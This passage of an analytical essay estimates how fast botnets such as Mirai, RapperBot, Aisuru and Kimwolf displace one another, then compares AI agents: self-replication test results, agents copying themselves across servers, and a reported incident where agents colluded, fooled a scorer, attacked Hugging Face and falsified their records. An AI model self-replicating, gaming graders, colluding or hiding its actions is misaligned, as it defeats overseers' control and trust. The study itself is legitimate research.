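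Prosecutors put RapperBot at roughly 65,000 to 95,000 devices. SQ Magazine reports a lower count by Amazon Web Services, of just over 45,000. A quarter of the botnet would be about 24,000 devices on the highest figure and 11,000 on the lowest.

McMillan doesn't say how long the capture took, but it can't have taken longer than the 40 days between the seizure and the article. Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout, quoted in October by Krebs on Security (2025), said that cleaned devices are generally infected with something else "within minutes of being plugged back in". He was speaking of vulnerable devices in general and gave no measurement for the devices RapperBot had infected.

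Nobody has published a breakdown of the other three quarters. Dobbins said the remaining botnets "pieced out" RapperBot's devices among themselves, but some devices may have kept running RapperBot, and owners may have cleaned or replaced others. If Aisuru was already much larger than its remaining rivals, then by the formula above it should have taken most of the freed devices it could infect. A share not far above a quarter would mean that it couldn't infect many of them, or that Menscher counted too early. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* describes intense fighting between the two botnets over one type of video recorder, so Aisuru could infect at least some of RapperBot's devices.

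#### How much Aisuru gained

Aisuru grew after the RapperBot takedown. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) reports Lumen's finding that Aisuru's daily average of active devices rose from around 50,000 to 200,000 within weeks. Chris Formosa of Lumen told CyberScoop that the seizure of RapperBot and the arrest of its alleged leader helped Aisuru and Kimwolf reach full strength.

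RapperBot's devices explain only part of this rise. The quarter of them that Aisuru took, 11,000 to 24,000 devices, would account for 7% to 16% of the 150,000 it gained. Even if Aisuru had captured all 95,000, more than a third of the rise would have come from elsewhere. Aisuru's operators were also adding devices by other means, including a breach of a router maker's update server in April 2025.

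Other counts show no rise. XLab reports that a leaked picture of Aisuru's control panel from late April showed more than 300,000 devices, and it gives about the same number for September. Lumen may have counted only devices active each day, while the panel may have included others. Krebs on Security gives estimates for October 2025 that range from 300,000 to at least 700,000. A gain of 24,000 devices is far too small to detect when estimates differ that much.

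Attack sizes don't show how much Aisuru gained from RapperBot's devices either. Menscher linked the captured devices to record-breaking attacks, and on 1 September Cloudflare reported one of 11.5 terabits per second. But according to Krebs on Security, Aisuru had already exceeded 11 terabits per second in May, before RapperBot's devices became available. Its attacks reached nearly 30 terabits per second on 6 October. By then it had probably gained far more devices from other sources than from RapperBot.

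The takedown also can't directly explain Kimwolf's growth, because Kimwolf spread mostly among Android TV boxes, while prosecutors describe RapperBot as a botnet mainly of video recorders and routers. RapperBot's devices could have helped indirectly, through Aisuru, which helped seed Kimwolf.

### Blocking servers while the operators are free

From early October 2025, Lumen blocked all traffic between its network and the control servers of Aisuru and Kimwolf. It blocked more than 550 servers in about four months, but Kimwolf more than doubled in size over the same period.

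Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the operators restored their operations within hours. Blocking a server leaves the malware running on infected devices, so the operators can direct those devices to a new server before rivals get in. FastNetMon reports that traffic to the servers hosting the malware rose sharply after later blocks, probably because the operators were trying to update their devices before losing them. Lumen's blocks may have slowed Kimwolf, but the available evidence includes no comparison case without blocking.

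Kimwolf's operators then looked for control channels that were harder to cut off. On 3 February 2026 they tried to connect 700,000 infected devices to I2P, an anonymity network of no more than about 55,000 computers, and accidentally disrupted the network. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 11 February that Kimwolf had just lost more than 600,000 devices because of a mistake by its operators. Benjamin Brundage of Synthient attributed the mistake to a falling-out between the operators and their more competent developers.

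Because of that mistake, Kimwolf lost at least six times as many devices as RapperBot ever had. If rivals reliably grow when a dominant botnet loses devices, other botnets that attack TV boxes should have grown quickly that month. Several were competing for the same boxes, but nobody seems to have published counts of their infections from before and after the loss.

### The action of 19 March 2026

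On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities seized domain names and servers used by the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The U.S. Department of Justice said the four botnets included more than three million infected devices in total. Akamai, a network company that assisted, estimated one to four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf alone, so such totals are rough.

The best measurements of the aftermath are in *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* by Bitsight, a security company that had been recording Aisuru's attack commands since February. In the three weeks before the takedown, Aisuru's operators issued about 1,559 commands a day. On 19 March the count dropped from 686 to zero overnight. Bitsight saw no more commands until 15 April, when it found a new version of the malware. After that, commands averaged 521 a day, with repeated gaps of several days.

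The operators tried to recover. In the week of 24 March, Bitsight counted 123 control-server addresses it had not seen before, but from mid-April the operators relied on about one active server a week.

Bitsight recorded commands and servers but not infected devices, so a botnet whose activity fell to a third of its former level might have kept more than a third of its devices. Aisuru's commands also depend on paying customers. Of the attacks Bitsight recorded, 98% lasted 60 seconds, a common length when operators sell access. Customers may have left after the police action, which would reduce the number of commands even if the devices stayed infected. In the three weeks when Bitsight recorded no commands, the operators may have sent some through servers it was not watching.

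Aisuru and Kimwolf were both still operating in the summer. On 29 and 30 June, Bitsight saw Aisuru's operators searching home networks for TV boxes and installing software that turned the boxes into proxies. On 7 July, it recorded the same activity from Kimwolf, through the same relay server. Canadian police had arrested a man on 20 May on suspicion of running Kimwolf, so someone else was presumably running it by July.

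### Louder or quieter successors

The RapperBot case is the strongest evidence that when a botnet is taken down, the next most aggressive one takes over its devices. Menscher gives a specific estimate, and Dobbins and Formosa describe the same process, but none of them has published device-by-device data. Confirming this would require a list of the devices RapperBot had infected and a later check of which malware each one carried.

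The March action offers less support for this view. The obvious candidate for a successor was a Mirai variant that Nokia Deepfield researchers described on 18 March, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026). It had infected tens of thousands of TV boxes, removed rival malware and installed apps to survive on the device. But it reached that size before the seizures, while Kimwolf was still competing for the same boxes. FastNetMon's article appeared a day after the seizures, too early to show whether the new botnet benefited from them. The other botnets that copied Kimwolf also date from before 19 March.

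Aisuru's decline is the best evidence that takedowns favour smaller and quieter botnets, though the evidence for "quieter" is weak. Aisuru came back with a third of its attack commands and then turned to renting out connections, which draws less attention than flooding websites. But Krebs on Security had already reported its move into that business in October 2025, when Aisuru was near its largest and five months before the March action, calling it "more low-key, lucrative and sustainable". Profit therefore explains the move at least as well as police pressure does. Bitsight also found that Aisuru became smaller without becoming stealthier, since a few long-lived servers are easier to block than dozens of short-lived ones.

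KadNap is a quiet botnet of more than 14,000 devices, mostly Asus routers, that hides its control servers in a peer-to-peer network. Lumen has watched it grow since August 2025. RapperBot was taken down that month, but there is no evidence that KadNap took over RapperBot's devices. Quiet botnets are harder to find, so they may have been just as common before the takedowns.

Police action is probably too rare to give quiet botnets much of an advantage. RapperBot ran for about four years before its seizure, Aisuru for about a year and a half, and Kimwolf for about seven months. Averaged over time, a seizure every seven months adds only 0.005 a day to a botnet's loss rate, while Mirai's variants in 2018 were losing devices at about two a day per infected router. A loud botnet that spreads even slightly faster than a quiet one can therefore outgrow it long before a seizure. The average understates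 the effect on an operator, who can lose every device at once. But the actions of August 2025 and March 2026 hit only five botnets in total, and at least two of those were operating again by the summer.

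## How fast variants displaced each other

Measuring how fast one botnet displaces another requires counts of both on several dates. The log-odds formula in the first section gives s from these counts. The best published series of such counts covers the Mirai botnets that competed in the autumn of 2016, around the time Mirai's source code was released.

### Sorting the control servers into groups

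Probes from different Mirai variants look alike, so Antonakakis and colleagues told the botnets apart by their control servers. Their samples contained 67 domain names and two fixed internet addresses that infected devices contacted for orders. The researchers extended this list using records of past domain lookups. They collected every address each name had pointed to, along with any other names that had pointed to that address at the same time, and repeated both steps with the new names and addresses. The linked names and addresses formed 33 clusters with no overlap. The smallest was a single server, and the largest had 112 names and 92 addresses.

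A large American internet provider supplied daily totals of its customers' domain-name lookups from August 2016 to February 2017. An infected device must look up its control server's name to find the server's address, so a larger botnet should produce more lookups. The original botnet, cluster 1, produced the most lookups in late September and early October. Clusters 2 and 6 overtook it in mid-October.

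A court case supports the grouping into clusters. The researchers had found no link between the original botnet and cluster 2, which carried out the attacks on Lonestar. *Inside Mirai the infamous IoT Botnet* (Bursztein, 2017) reports that Daniel Kaye, the author of another Mirai variant, admitted taking $10,000 from a Liberian internet provider to attack Lonestar, its competitor.

The method can still go wrong in two ways. It splits an operator who keeps separate servers into several clusters, and Bursztein thinks there were fewer operators than clusters, partly because clusters 6, 15 and 26 attacked the same Minecraft servers. It can also merge operators who rent the same server. *How the Grinch Stole IoT* (2016), by Black Lotus Labs, the research group of a network company now called Lumen, reports that a new Mirai control server appeared on 2 October, two days after the code release,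 and shared an address with the original botnet's report server in the following days. Black Lotus Labs could not tell whether the original author had moved or two people were renting the same machine. The grouping rule would probably put both servers in one cluster, so the series would not show any competition between their operators.

### What the change of leader implies

Antonakakis and colleagues plotted the daily lookups but gave exact numbers only for each cluster's busiest day. Their description gives only rough limits on each botnet's share of the lookups. A botnet that dominated must have had more than about half, and once two others had each overtaken it, it had at most a third. The dates are just as imprecise, since "early October" to "mid-October" could mean one week or three. The table gives the newcomers' daily advantage, s, under several interpretations of these shares and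 dates.

| Fall in the original botnet's share | Over 7 days | Over 14 days | Over 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 33% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 75% to 25% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 90% to 10% | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

A fall from 90% to 10% over two to three weeks would give an s of 0.2 to 0.3 per day. That is a reasonable guess, but the description is consistent with any value from 0.03 to 0.6.

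Black Lotus Labs' counts allow a rough check. By 19 October, the control server that appeared on 2 October had communicated with about 25% of the devices that the original had. If the new botnet began with between 0.01% and 1% as many devices as the original, its advantage averaged 0.2 to 0.5 a day over those 17 days. This different kind of data gives the same order of magnitude, but the starting size is a guess and the two botnets may have had the same owner.

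### What can distort the estimate

A bias distorts s only if it changes over time. Suppose that each device in one botnet looks up its server three times as often as each device in another. Lookup counts then overstate the ratio of the first botnet to the second by a factor of three on every date. This adds 1.1 to the logarithm of the ratio each time, and the 1.1 cancels when one date is subtracted from another. If the factor instead rose from one to three over two weeks, s would be off by 0.08 a day, which is a lot when the estimate is 0.2.

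#### Lookups and devices

Cluster 6 may well have produced about three times as many lookups per device as the original Mirai botnet. In early November the security company Flashpoint put the largest active Mirai botnet at 92,000 to 96,000 devices, compared with more than 300,000 for the original, according to CyberScoop's *Mirai botnet ‘fracturing,’ weakening say researchers*. On its busiest day, however, cluster 6 had slightly more lookups than the original ever had. If Flashpoint's largest botnet was cluster 6 and had not already shrunk, its devices each made about 3.4 times as many lookups at this provider as the original's did, or a larger share of them were American. A constant factor of that size would not change s, but it would mean that the lead changed four to six days later than the lookups suggest.

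The factor may also have changed. Until the end of September, the original botnet's operator moved its control server to a new address about every two days, and each move probably produced extra lookups. Black Lotus Labs' list then shows a single address from 30 September to 18 October. The original botnet's lookups could have fallen when the moves stopped, even if it kept every device, which would make the estimate of s too high.

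Other lookups probably did not come from infected devices. The provider recorded lookups for cluster 2 on 1 August, the first day of the data and two months before Mirai's code became public. At least 17% of Mirai's domain names had belonged to an earlier owner and expired before someone registered them again. The clusters also contain names that look like those of food shops and bitcoin sites, perhaps because these shared a rented server with the botnet.

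Cluster 2's busiest day, 21 October, is also odd because it came three days before the researchers' first sample of that variant and five days before its first recorded attack. On the same day, cluster 6 attacked Dyn, a company that answers domain name lookups for many websites, and many lookups failed. Programs often repeat a failed lookup. If cluster 2's domain names depended on Dyn, part of its peak would be repeated lookups caused by the outage.

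#### One provider and many addresses

A single American provider is a poor sample of a botnet whose infections were mostly outside the United States. Antonakakis and colleagues' count for 21 September put less than 2.2% of infections in the United States, while Black Lotus Labs put the share at 29%, the highest of any country. Black Lotus Labs saw only what touched its own network, a large American backbone. Its count also covers several weeks, during which the mix of countries may have changed.

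Infection counts also differ greatly between providers. Noroozian and colleagues found that the number of subscribers explained 55% of the variation in Mirai infections across the 342 providers they studied, and that providers of similar size could still differ a thousandfold. If clusters 2 and 6 happened to do well on the cameras that this provider's customers owned, the series would show a change of leader that did not happen worldwide.

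Clean-up by American providers came too late to explain the October change. From 2 November, traffic from infected devices dropped sharply at Verizon Business and Comcast, and by 6 November the United States had left the security company Rapid7's list of the ten worst-affected countries (Rapid7, 2016). Bob Rudis of Rapid7 said that this traffic is fairly easy to identify and that a provider could stop it. According to CyberScoop, Mirai's control servers are also easy to spot and block. If a provider blocked one cluster's servers, that cluster would collapse in the provider's records but continue elsewhere, so an estimate of s from November or later would be much riskier.

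Changes in home IP addresses inflate a count of devices more the longer it runs, but they don't affect a count of lookups. By 19 October, Black Lotus Labs had been watching the original for 35 days and the new botnet for 17. If the longer observation doubled the original's count relative to the new botnet's, the new botnet's s was about 0.04 a day higher than the figure above.

#### Which variants the traps catch

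Researchers can follow a control server only if they have a malware sample that contains its name. Antonakakis and colleagues' honeypots started on 2 November, and those of the network company Akamai on 10 November. For October they depended on files others had uploaded to VirusTotal, or on variants still around in November. A botnet that rose and fell within October without anyone uploading a sample would be missing, and the shares of the others would be too high.

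Both sets of honeypots ran in public clouds, so a variant programmed to skip cloud addresses would rarely reach them. Griffioen found in 2018 that some malware authors avoided networks that measurement projects commonly use. His own honeypots were not confined to clouds and imitated eight kinds of device, which should reduce this bias.

#### Operators who move or quit

Moving a botnet to a new control server can also look like one variant displacing another. Suppose that infections last 12 hours on average, as on routers in 2018, and that the loader reinfects every lost device under the new name. The old name's share of devices would fall from 90% to 10% in 1.1 days, which looks like an s of 4 a day although no device has changed owner. Such a move seems to have happened in October 2016. One Mirai control domain in Black Lotus Labs' list was last active on 13 October, and another appeared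 the next day on two addresses that the first had used. The grouping method detects this kind of move from the shared addresses, but misses it if the operator rents new servers.

The most serious problem is that the original botnet's operator may have stopped maintaining it. According to Bursztein, the operator announced his retirement in the post in which he released the code. The control server stopped changing address the same day. Black Lotus Labs last saw the botnet's report server on 15 October, when several other servers on the list were still active. Without a report server, a Mirai botnet can only shrink. The change of leader in mid-October could therefore show how quickly rivals overtake an abandoned botnet.

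### The episodes side by side

The other contests have even fewer recorded counts. The table below lists those with at least one usable number. Each s is a daily rate calculated from figures in earlier sections.

| Date and contest | Trait that differed | Time to displacement | Estimated s per day | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001: Code Red version 2 against version 1 | Seed for choosing targets | Hours | About 27 | Unknown number of machines infected by hand at the start |
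| October 2016: Mirai clusters 2 and 6 against the original | None known for cluster 6 | One to three weeks | 0.03 to 0.6 | The original's operator probably quit |
| November 2016: Mirai variant with the router attack against the rest | New way into routers | About four days to reach half of the family | 1 to 2 | Most of its devices were new to Mirai |
| Early 2018: MASUTA in Vietnam against other variants | One added login | None, but it grew fourfold in a day | Up to 1.5 | A loader may have worked through a list |
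| Early 2018: MIORI against MASUTA | Length of infection | None seen | Cannot be estimated | Operators reinfect lost devices |
| Spring 2018: new version of Hajime against the old one | Whatever the update changed | About a day | About 9 | The operator replaced the code |
| 2021: Kinsing against 8220 on one server | Hiding, frequent new instructions | At most 13 minutes each time | Cannot be estimated | A single server |
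| August 2025: Aisuru against RapperBot | Not known | At most 40 days | Cannot be estimated | Police had taken over RapperBot |
| December 2025: Kimwolf against Aisuru | Entry through proxy services | None, but Kimwolf almost doubled in a week | About 0.1 | The operators found the devices |

Version 1 of Code Red gained a steady 27 or so machines a day on a base of perhaps 190, so its growth rate was close to zero and s is nearly equal to version 2's growth rate of 1.1 an hour. The estimate for the router attack is based on the assumption that the new variant had between 0.1% and 1% of Mirai's devices on 26 November and half of them four days later. The estimates for MASUTA and Kimwolf depend on their rivals' numbers staying constant.

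Netsky, Welchia, Pacha and SpyEye are missing because nobody published a count of the computers their rivals lost. Each removed other malware, or at least had code meant to remove it, so data are scarcest for the contests in which a program targeted its rivals most directly.

### Speed by type of contest

Variants gained share fastest where devices were not already infected. Code Red version 2 could have gone from 1% to 99% in about eight hours. For the two Mirai variants with a new way into devices, the log odds of their share rose by about 1 to 2 a day, so the same rise would take five to nine days. One of them used a router attack that faded within about two weeks, once providers had patched the routers. The other, MASUTA, used a new login that helped only while there were recorders left to enter.

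Eviction takes minutes on one machine, but its speed across a population is unknown. Data from early 2018 set an upper limit. In six weeks, about 28,000 of 204,000 devices (14%) changed variant at least once. If one variant had started with 1% of the devices and gained from every change, it would have ended with about 15%, which gives an s of 0.07 a day. For a variant that started with 40%, s would be 0.01. These figures include devices that changed variant after a reboot, so eviction alone must have been slower. However, Mirai's variants had inherited the same kill routine, so the limit doesn't apply to a contest in which only one side can evict.

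By the end of September 2016, Mirai's author had added code to kill rivals, including the older Gafgyt, which brought the two closer to such a contest. Of the devices that Black Lotus Labs was confident Mirai had infected, 24% also belonged to botnets used in Gafgyt attacks. Nobody recorded which malware infected them first, or whether Mirai removed Gafgyt. If the group's list of Gafgyt devices was reasonably complete, removing Gafgyt can explain at most a quarter of Mirai's size.

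No published series shows a persistent variant overtaking a faster-spreading one, although measured infection times suggest that persistence should give a large advantage. At one provider in 2018, devices stayed infected with MIORI for an average of 106 minutes and with MASUTA for 32. If both had spread equally fast, the ratio of MIORI to MASUTA infections would have grown at an exponential rate of 31 per day, taking MIORI from 1% to 99% of their combined infections in seven hours. No such rapid takeover has been recorded, probably because operators quickly reinfect lost devices. The examples in the section on reboots suggest a rate of about 0.05 per day, at which a takeover would take six months, longer than most studies last.

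After a takedown, the seized botnet loses devices as they restart or crash. If infections last 12 hours on average, it shrinks at an exponential rate of 2 per day, so any surviving rival gains on it at least that fast, whatever the rival's code. The rival's own growth can be much slower. Aisuru rose from about 50,000 to 200,000 daily active devices in "weeks". If that means three to six weeks, it grew at a rate of 0.03 to 0.07 per day, mostly on devices that had never belonged to RapperBot.

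### How much of the speed comes from the code

The evidence supports little more than order-of-magnitude estimates of s. A value in the tens per day has occurred once, in a worm that spread without a loader through a nearly empty pool. Values around 1 per day occurred when a variant had a new way into devices that its rivals could not reach. In October 2016 and December 2025, when established botnets competed for more ordinary advantages, s was nearer 0.1 per day, to within a factor of several. At that rate, a variant would grow from a 1% share to 99% in about three months if its advantage lasted that long.

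Only the difference in how fast the two Code Red versions spread is clearly due to the code, because the versions were otherwise identical and the worm copied itself without an operator's help. The router attack and MASUTA's extra login were also part of the code, and every copy of those variants inherited them. They account for much of the growth, but an operator's loader may also have sped it up, and no comparison separates the effect of the code from that of the loader.

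In the October series, none of the difference can be credited to the code. Cluster 6, the largest newcomer, showed no changes over time, and its operator had started from the program that the original botnet's author released. Operators can therefore produce an s of 0.2 to 0.3 a day with nearly the same software, through better servers, more attention or a rival's departure. A new feature in a Mirai variant would have to give a larger advantage before anyone could recognise its effect in lookup data like these.

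## Where capable AI agents differ from malware

The malware in the record does only what its code specifies until a person changes the code. An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it run commands and react to the results, so it can deal with machines its developers never considered. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. To copy itself, an agent has to put its weights, harness and instructions on another machine and start them there.

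The evidence that agents can do this comes from controlled tests, so there is no record of agents competing for machines as there is for Mirai. Those tests and the formula for s allow only an estimate of whether one kind of agent would displace another faster than malware variants do.

### Tests of self-copying

RepliBench, published in 2025, is a set of 20 tests of the component skills of self-copying, such as obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

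The institute cautions that its tests simplify real actions and that the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. A real attempt needs several steps to work in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13% of the time.

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, telling an agent to break into a vulnerable server, copy a language model onto it and start the copy. Agents based on Qwen, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's weights because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

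| Model doing the copying | Runs that ended with a working copy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) |
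| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) |

In another test, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada with one set of instructions. It copied itself to a server in the United States, the new copy then copied itself to Finland, and the next one to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

The servers were easy targets because Air and colleagues gave each one a single simple flaw and no defences. They also told the agent which machine to attack, so the test left out the search for suitable machines, which they think is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

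All these agents were following instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment on whether agents copy themselves without being told to. The agents had to keep an online service running as demand changed, and they could start more copies of themselves. Some model families started far too many copies, while others stayed within their limits. Larger models in a family were more likely to start too many, but some highly capable models never did, and models that reason explicitly were more restrained.

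The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had found no evidence of models copying themselves spontaneously. The two findings are compatible, since adding copies is an ordinary way to handle heavy demand. The difference between families matters more for selection, because every copy of the weights inherits the tendency to make copies.

### Machines

Mirai ran on cheap cameras, but the largest Qwen model in the test needs two data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The smaller models need one processor, at $1 to $2 an hour. Air and colleagues say only a small fraction of the servers reachable over the internet have suitable processors.

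Faster spreaders displace others more slowly when the pool is small, because it fills up before they can overcome a rival's head start, as in the earlier example of two botnets.

Once the pool of available machines is full, competition between agents should be harsher than between router botnets. Several botnets can share a router, which helped some of Mirai's weaker variants survive. The weights of the largest Qwen model take up about 119 GB, so two copies don't fit into 160 GB of memory. Even if the agent already on a machine failed to lock a newcomer out, the two could not both stay, so the newcomer would have to evict it or go elsewhere. This favours a single winner and so speeds displacement.

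Agents on servers would probably also keep their machines longer than Mirai did. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of ten days for the median time a company takes to detect an intruder. They add that large file transfers and heavy processor use could reveal an agent, but both are routine on servers built for AI. If detection were the only cause of loss, the loss rate d would be about 0.07 a day, against 2 a day for Mirai on routers in 2018. When infections last longer, more persistent variants take longer to displace others. A Mirai variant that halved its loss rate would have gained s = 1 a day, enough to go from 1% to 99% in about nine days. An agent that halved its own would gain only 0.035 a day and need almost nine months.

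### Copying time

Slammer was 404 bytes long. The 119 GB of weights in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B are roughly 300 million times as large. The time needed to send them depends on the connection:

| Connection speed | Time to send 119 GB |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 16 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 1.6 minutes |

Air and colleagues report that a whole replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy immediately started on the next machine and never failed, the number of copies would double in that time. Code Red version 2 doubled every 37 minutes, so the size of the file does not rule out a fast worm. But if each copy made one attempt an hour and one in three attempts succeeded, the number of copies would double every 2.4 hours, compared with 75 minutes for Mirai.

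A smaller model copies faster, but this gives it a large advantage only if copying takes up most of the time between infections. Suppose one agent needs an hour to copy itself and a rival with a smaller model needs half an hour. If vulnerable machines are easy to find, the rival goes from 1% to 99% of their combined copies in about 13 hours. If each agent first has to search for 24 hours, the first doubles every 25 hours and the rival every 24.5, and the same takeover lasts nearly two years. Because suitable servers are rare, the second case is closer to what one should expect today.

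### Paying for computers

Botnet operators use other people's devices for free. An agent could do the same, but it could also rent computers, and the strongest models tested in RepliBench performed best on the steps needed to rent them.

None of these tests measured what an agent could earn on its own, so the following figures are invented. A copy earns $72 a day and pays $36 a day for its processor. Each new copy needs a week's rent in advance, or $252. The daily profit of $36 pays for a seventh of a new copy, so the number of copies doubles in about five days. A rival that earned 10% more would have a selection coefficient s of just under 0.03 a day, and would need roughly a year to go from 1% to 99% of the population.

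AI agents that rent processors don't need to remove each other from machines while there are still processors available to rent, so one variant would displace another slowly. Which variant spread would depend on how much money it earned rather than how well it broke into computers. Patches and lockouts would not stop such an agent, but a rental company could by closing its account.

### Control servers

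Mirai's variants depended on their operators' loaders and control servers. According to Air and colleagues, a running copy of an open-weight model needs nothing from the machine it came from. In this respect it resembles Hajime and Mozi more than Mirai.

Hajime's operator replaced its code everywhere in about a day, one of the fastest displacements in the record. Agents without a shared update channel could not be replaced this way. A better version would have to spread from machine to machine, which would take longer but would be selection on the code, as it was with Code Red.

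Two kinds of agent would keep a central point of control. In some of the runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, instead of copying them from the previous machine. The website then does part of a loader's job, because whoever controls the file decides what later copies receive. An agent that runs on a company's own model, such as Claude or GPT, also has a central point of control, because it depends on that company for every step unless someone steals the weights. The company can cut it off or switch it to a new version in a day.

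### Who writes the changes

People wrote nearly all the recorded changes in malware. AI agents could write their own changes, but copying alone produces none, because a copied file of weights is identical to the original.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested how far different ways of copying allow evolution. The first experiments used tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Each model wrote out a program that served as its genome, and running the program trained a new model to write the same program. Mistakes in writing were the mutations.

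Hintze started a population of 100 from an ancestor that copied itself exactly only 5.5% of the time. Each model had a fixed amount of computing, so models that used less of it per copy and copied more accurately left more working offspring. After 16 generations, the surviving models copied themselves exactly 92% of the time, and two mutations had spread to all of them. This clearly demonstrates natural selection among language models, though only their ability to copy improved.

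Copying speed alone was a poor measure of success. In an earlier run, Hintze favored parents that had used fewer resources to develop. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places, and the population died out in the next generation because the mutant's offspring could not reproduce. BrickerBot had a similar weakness, since it left no copies on the devices it destroyed.

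Hintze then let models copy their weights directly, using a program that changed a few weights each time. This is closer to how an AI agent would spread. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated. Twelve survived because a mutation disabled the instruction that made the changes, so every later copy was exact. Exact copying gives a lineage an immediate advantage, because none of its offspring are broken, but the lineage can no longer adapt. In further runs where Hintze gave exact copies no offspring, every population died out.

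An agent could also train a new model on its own output. Hintze tried this with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. After about two days of training on a data-centre processor, the child could reproduce its genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it beat chance by only about a third as much as its parent did. Training a population of 100 children more thoroughly would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Capable models cannot currently evolve this way.

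Hintze also considers, but does not test, an agent that copies its weights and then trains the copy further on material it has inherited and altered. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes three kinds of such change in AI systems. Selection among existing versions is Darwinian. Learned improvements that later versions inherit are Lamarckian, after the biologist who thought animals pass on what they acquire in life. In agent-directed evolution, the agent controls how much effort goes into the search for improvements. No worm decides how to improve itself, so malware has had only the first two kinds, and the second only if an operator's lessons count as the botnet's.

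Agents that write their own changes would spread useful features faster than malware operators do. This could slow the displacement of one variant by another, because a feature gives the first variant to have it an advantage only until rivals copy it. With s = 0.2 a day and rivals that catch up within a day, a variant that starts at 1% of the population reaches only 1.2%.

### Finding new ways in

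Mirai could enter only devices whose passwords were on its list, and a variant with a new way to break in sometimes gained share at s = 1 to 2 a day. The agents in Air and colleagues' tests had no such list and found four different kinds of flaw without being told which to look for.

All copies of one model share this ability, so it gives none of them an advantage over the others, but it would matter between models. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 33% of its runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 13%. If both made one attempt an hour, s would be about 4 a day in favour of the first, and its share would rise from 1% to 99% in a little over two days, faster than any Mirai variant in the record. This estimate assumes an endless supply of easy servers and rests on 16 successes for one model and four for the other, so the true figure could be far lower.

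A new model can also replace an old one without competing with it. Of two generations of Qwen with the same number of weights, the older made no working copies in 25 runs and the newer made four in 31. An agent able to download the newer model could install it in place of its own, much as a loader installs the latest file on every newly infected device. Only the harness and the instructions would then come from the earlier copy.

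### Agents that cooperated

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, based on several of its models, through a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the isolation failed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI, together with a researcher from Redwood Research.

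About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had received impossible tasks and looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents divided up the work, with one of them sending roughly a tenth of all the assignments. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts on to others, and of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own task so that the others could learn from the results. METR warns that its data are incomplete and that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

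The agents in July came from at least two models and organised themselves. Worms and botnets do not do this. Infected devices work together because their operator's code is written to make them, and rival operators attack each other.

The incident was still not a test of selection. OpenAI had started every agent and none of them copied itself, so an agent that did well left no more descendants than one that did badly. The agents also had little to compete for. A trick that fooled the scorer would have worked for all of them, and one agent's passing score did not reduce another's. Two agents that need the same processor do have something to compete for, and nobody has shown that they would cooperate.

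If copies of one model did cooperate, they would have no reason to evict each other, which would slow displacement among close relatives. Cooperation could speed up the displacement of outsiders, since 700 agents working together can break into machines that a single agent can't. Two groups that can evict each other might also agree to divide the machines between them. The developers of Zeus and SpyEye ended their rivalry by agreement, and a deal like that stops displacement altogether.

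Agents may also be better at hiding. They researched how to tamper with the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. Kinsing kept its server in 2021 largely because its rival's script could not recognise it. Better hiding slows displacement by protecting whichever agent already holds a machine, and it makes any displacement harder for outsiders to measure.

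### Language models as authors in Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which short programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory. A warrior wins by crashing the others and being the last one running. Some warriors scatter instructions that stop any program that runs them, and others copy themselves throughout the memory.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and improve warriors. In each round, the model repeatedly rewrote existing warriors, a simulator tested them in battle, and the system kept the best warrior of each behavioural type. The round's champion then joined the opponents for the next round.

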